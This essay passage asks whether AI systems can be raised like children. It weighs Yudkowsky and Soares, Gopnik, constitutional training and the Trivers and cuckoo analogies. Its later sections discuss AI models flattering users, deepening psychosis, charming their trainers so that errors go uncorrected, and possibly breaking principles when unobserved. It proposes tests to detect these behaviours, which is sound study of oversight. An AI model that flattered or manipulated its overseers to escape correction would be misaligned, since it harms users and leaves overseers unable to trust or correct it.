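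An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after a loving childhood. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that is simply kind should be easier to build than one that becomes kind if people treat it well, so anyone who couldn't build the first couldn't build the second.

That last step has not held up well. Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were going to write a child's emotional responses "line by line", and nobody builds language models like that. A model learns to predict human writing, and in doing so acquires a huge number of conditional responses that its developers don't know how to design, including the ways that people in stories answer kindness and betrayal. The training on insecure code that turned a model malicious clearly changed some of these responses, though not in a way that a parent would have predicted.

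Yudkowsky and Soares give a later version of the objection in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, part of their book's online supplement. They argue that upbringing works on people because human brains already have the drives it relies on and are predisposed to become either cruel or kind. The Soviet Union tried to produce a selfless New Soviet Man and failed, they say, because it could not override human nature. They accept that a model can imitate human traits, but point out that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk.

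The comparison with drunkenness is more persuasive about what goes on inside the AI than about how it behaves. An AI that imitated a drunk driver while driving a car would crash the car. Similarly, imitated kindness would protect people as long as it controlled what the AI did. It is uncertain whether it would still do so once the AI no longer needed anyone's approval, and no human text or training session fully reproduces that situation.

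The Soviet example supports both sides. It shows that a teacher can't instill any values they choose, but the obstacle was human nature, which an AI lacks. An AI may have other tendencies that make it hard to teach, or it may be easier to teach than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite ChatGPT's apparent enthusiasm for leading mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis as a sign that its values aren't human. If training on people's approval caused this behavior, ChatGPT was too responsive to its training.

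The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that large language models are the kind of thing that can be raised. In a talk that the John Templeton Foundation supported and describes on its website, she called them a cultural technology, like writing or libraries. She compared them to the folktale in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply the carrots, onions and chicken. Asked what would change her mind, she described a system that explored the outside world by itself and revised what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does. Reinforcement learning goes some way towards this, because a model tries things and changes according to what happens, but developers usually choose the tasks and the rewards.

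### Written principles as an upbringing

Gopnik has also made one of the better cases for learning from parents. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, written when GPT-3 was a leading model, she points out that people have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their values. Carers pass on what earlier generations learned, but they also give children a protected place to try out their own goals. Each generation faces a somewhat different world, so children who could only obey would do badly in it. Carers also come to count the child's interests as their own, rather than bargaining with the child.

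Gopnik describes the aim of producing somebody with good judgement who may come to disagree with you. That aim can't be expressed with a thumbs-up button, and she offers no training method for it. The closest current practice is character training, in which developers train a model towards a described personality and set of values. Anthropic does this for Claude with a written constitution.

In the method Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmfulness in reinforcement learning. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is far longer than the first, and much of it explains the company's reasons for what it wants. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest,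 to care about users' long-term wellbeing, and to avoid flattering or manipulating them. It compares how Claude's character emerges from training to how a person's emerges from their nature and experiences.

Written principles give a model the unemotional channel that Turing wanted. A single sentence about not encouraging unhealthy dependence covers cases that thousands of ratings might miss, and an explanation can help the model in situations that the writers never imagined. Charming behaviour might win a higher mark from a tired rater, but it doesn't change the principles. Outsiders can also read the principles and object to them.

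The weakness of written principles is that a model has to interpret them. If the model that judges the answers mistakes flattery for kindness, it will approve of flattery, and the model being trained will learn the same mistake. OpenAI's written guidance didn't prevent the flattering update to GPT-4o. Written material can still shape a model's behavior, as adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the training text did. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the model would keep to its principles when it could benefit from breaking them and expected nobody to notice.

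Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, because imperfect training could leave Claude with bad values without Claude realising it. This is a sensible safeguard that most parents lack, but it works only if the overseers notice that something is wrong and are willing to act.

### When the pupil charms the teacher

Overseers have feelings that AI can influence, and Liesl Yearsley's essay *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) gives an early account of how this happens. The essay, which ends with the line "AI needs a mother," draws on Yearsley's experience running Cognea from 2007 to 2014. Companies used Cognea's software to build automated agents such as bankers, companions and fitness coaches. Yearsley recalls that people talked to these agents for longer than to human staff doing the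 same job, and volunteered details of their love lives and even their passwords. According to Yearsley, Cognea could double a client's sales, or lengthen use from a few seconds to an hour or more a day.

Yearsley's account is testimony from someone whose business sold these agents, and it has no control groups or detailed data. The statement that Cognea got every change in behaviour it wanted goes far beyond anything in the randomised trials, and founders may remember their successes best. The account is better evidence that people bonded with agents much simpler than today's chatbots, even when the agent was a banker. Their affection showed what people respond to, but it isn't evidence of what the software valued. Yearsley also noticed that people became more abusive towards neutral or subservient agents, which is discouraging for anyone who wants users to be role models for AI.

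The worry about raising an AI has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An AI's manner can win people's affection | Good, from randomised trials |
| The same manner can come from AIs with different values | Indirect |
| Affection makes a carer correct the AI less | Conjecture |
| Missing or mistaken corrections make the AI behave worse | Partial, mostly from simulated users |

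Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to make chatbots warmer without trying to improve their values, so warmth is a poor guide to good character. Suppose a carer thinks it equally likely that a model cares about people or only seeks approval. If both kinds of model would comfort a sad user 95% of the time, watching one do so should not change the carer's opinion. A test in which honesty is unwelcome is more informative. If the caring model would tell the painful truth 90% of the time and the approval-seeking one 30%, hearing the truth should raise the carer's confidence that the model cares from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

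The companion trials couldn't test whether attachment weakens correction, because the participants weren't training the chatbots. The campaign to save GPT-4o suggests that it might, because supporters were defending a model known for flattery. But they weren't responsible for correcting the model, and some may have missed it for practical reasons. Attachment could also lead people to correct an AI more. Parents correct their own children far more often than a stranger's, because they care how their children turn out.

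If affection did make carers more lenient, a small change could matter. Suppose a trainer normally objects to 80 of every 100 misleading answers, and fondness for the model lowers this to 70. The number that go unchallenged rises from 20 to 30, a 50% increase. If training treats silence as approval, it will reinforce all 30.

Current training limits this danger because paid raters mostly read short exchanges, which give them little time to become attached, though a flattering answer can still sway them. The risk is greater if a company trains on feedback from long-term users of a companion app, or if the staff who decide on a release have grown fond of the model. Researchers could test whether attachment makes trainers correct fewer errors by giving them a warm or a reserved chatbot for several weeks, planting the same errors in both, and counting how many each group corrected.

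### Babies and cuckoos

Human babies also steer their carers. They cry, and later smile, and their parents get up in the night or break off a conversation to attend to them. Toddlers sometimes pretend to cry. Yet most children learn their society's language and basic rules, so a carer whose feelings are easy to steer can still pass on values. The feelings may even help, since a parent who felt little for the baby would probably spend less time teaching it.

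Evolution limits how far a child's interests diverge from its parents', however. In 1974, the biologist Robert Trivers analysed the conflict that remains. Suppose a chick can take food from another chick in the nest, gaining B while the other loses C, both measured in expected descendants. A parent equally related to both does best if this happens only when B is greater than C. Natural selection favours a chick that takes the food whenever

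B > r × C

Here r is how closely related the two chicks are, which is ½ for full siblings. Parent and chick therefore disagree only when B is between C/2 and C.

A common cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest has no genetic stake in its hosts (r is zero), so selection favours taking anything that helps it at all. After hatching, it pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest. It then begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers, whose care is real, wear themselves out feeding it.

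An AI has no genetic relatives, so its closest equivalent to relatedness (r) is how much it cares about what happens to the people raising it. A baby begins life with a stake in its family and a brain like its parents'. Upbringing is supposed to give an AI that stake, so arguing from babies assumes much of what needs to be proved. The comparison also leaves out scale, because a badly raised model may talk to millions of people at once, while a spoiled child troubles one household.

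The cuckoo comparison leaves out just as much in the other direction. Cuckoos evolved to exploit their hosts, and nobody has bred language models for that, though training a chatbot to hold users' attention would push in the same direction. A cuckoo chick has no use for a warbler's way of life, while a model learns from an enormous record of human life before anyone starts to correct it. People can also look inside a model and retrain it, which warblers can't do with a chick.

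Some cuckoo hosts defend themselves. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon some of the cuckoo chicks in their nests. One clue they seem to use is that the chick is alone, which it cannot hide by begging. Developers can look for similar clues by testing a model in situations where honesty will lose it approval, and by giving the decision to people who have never chatted with it.
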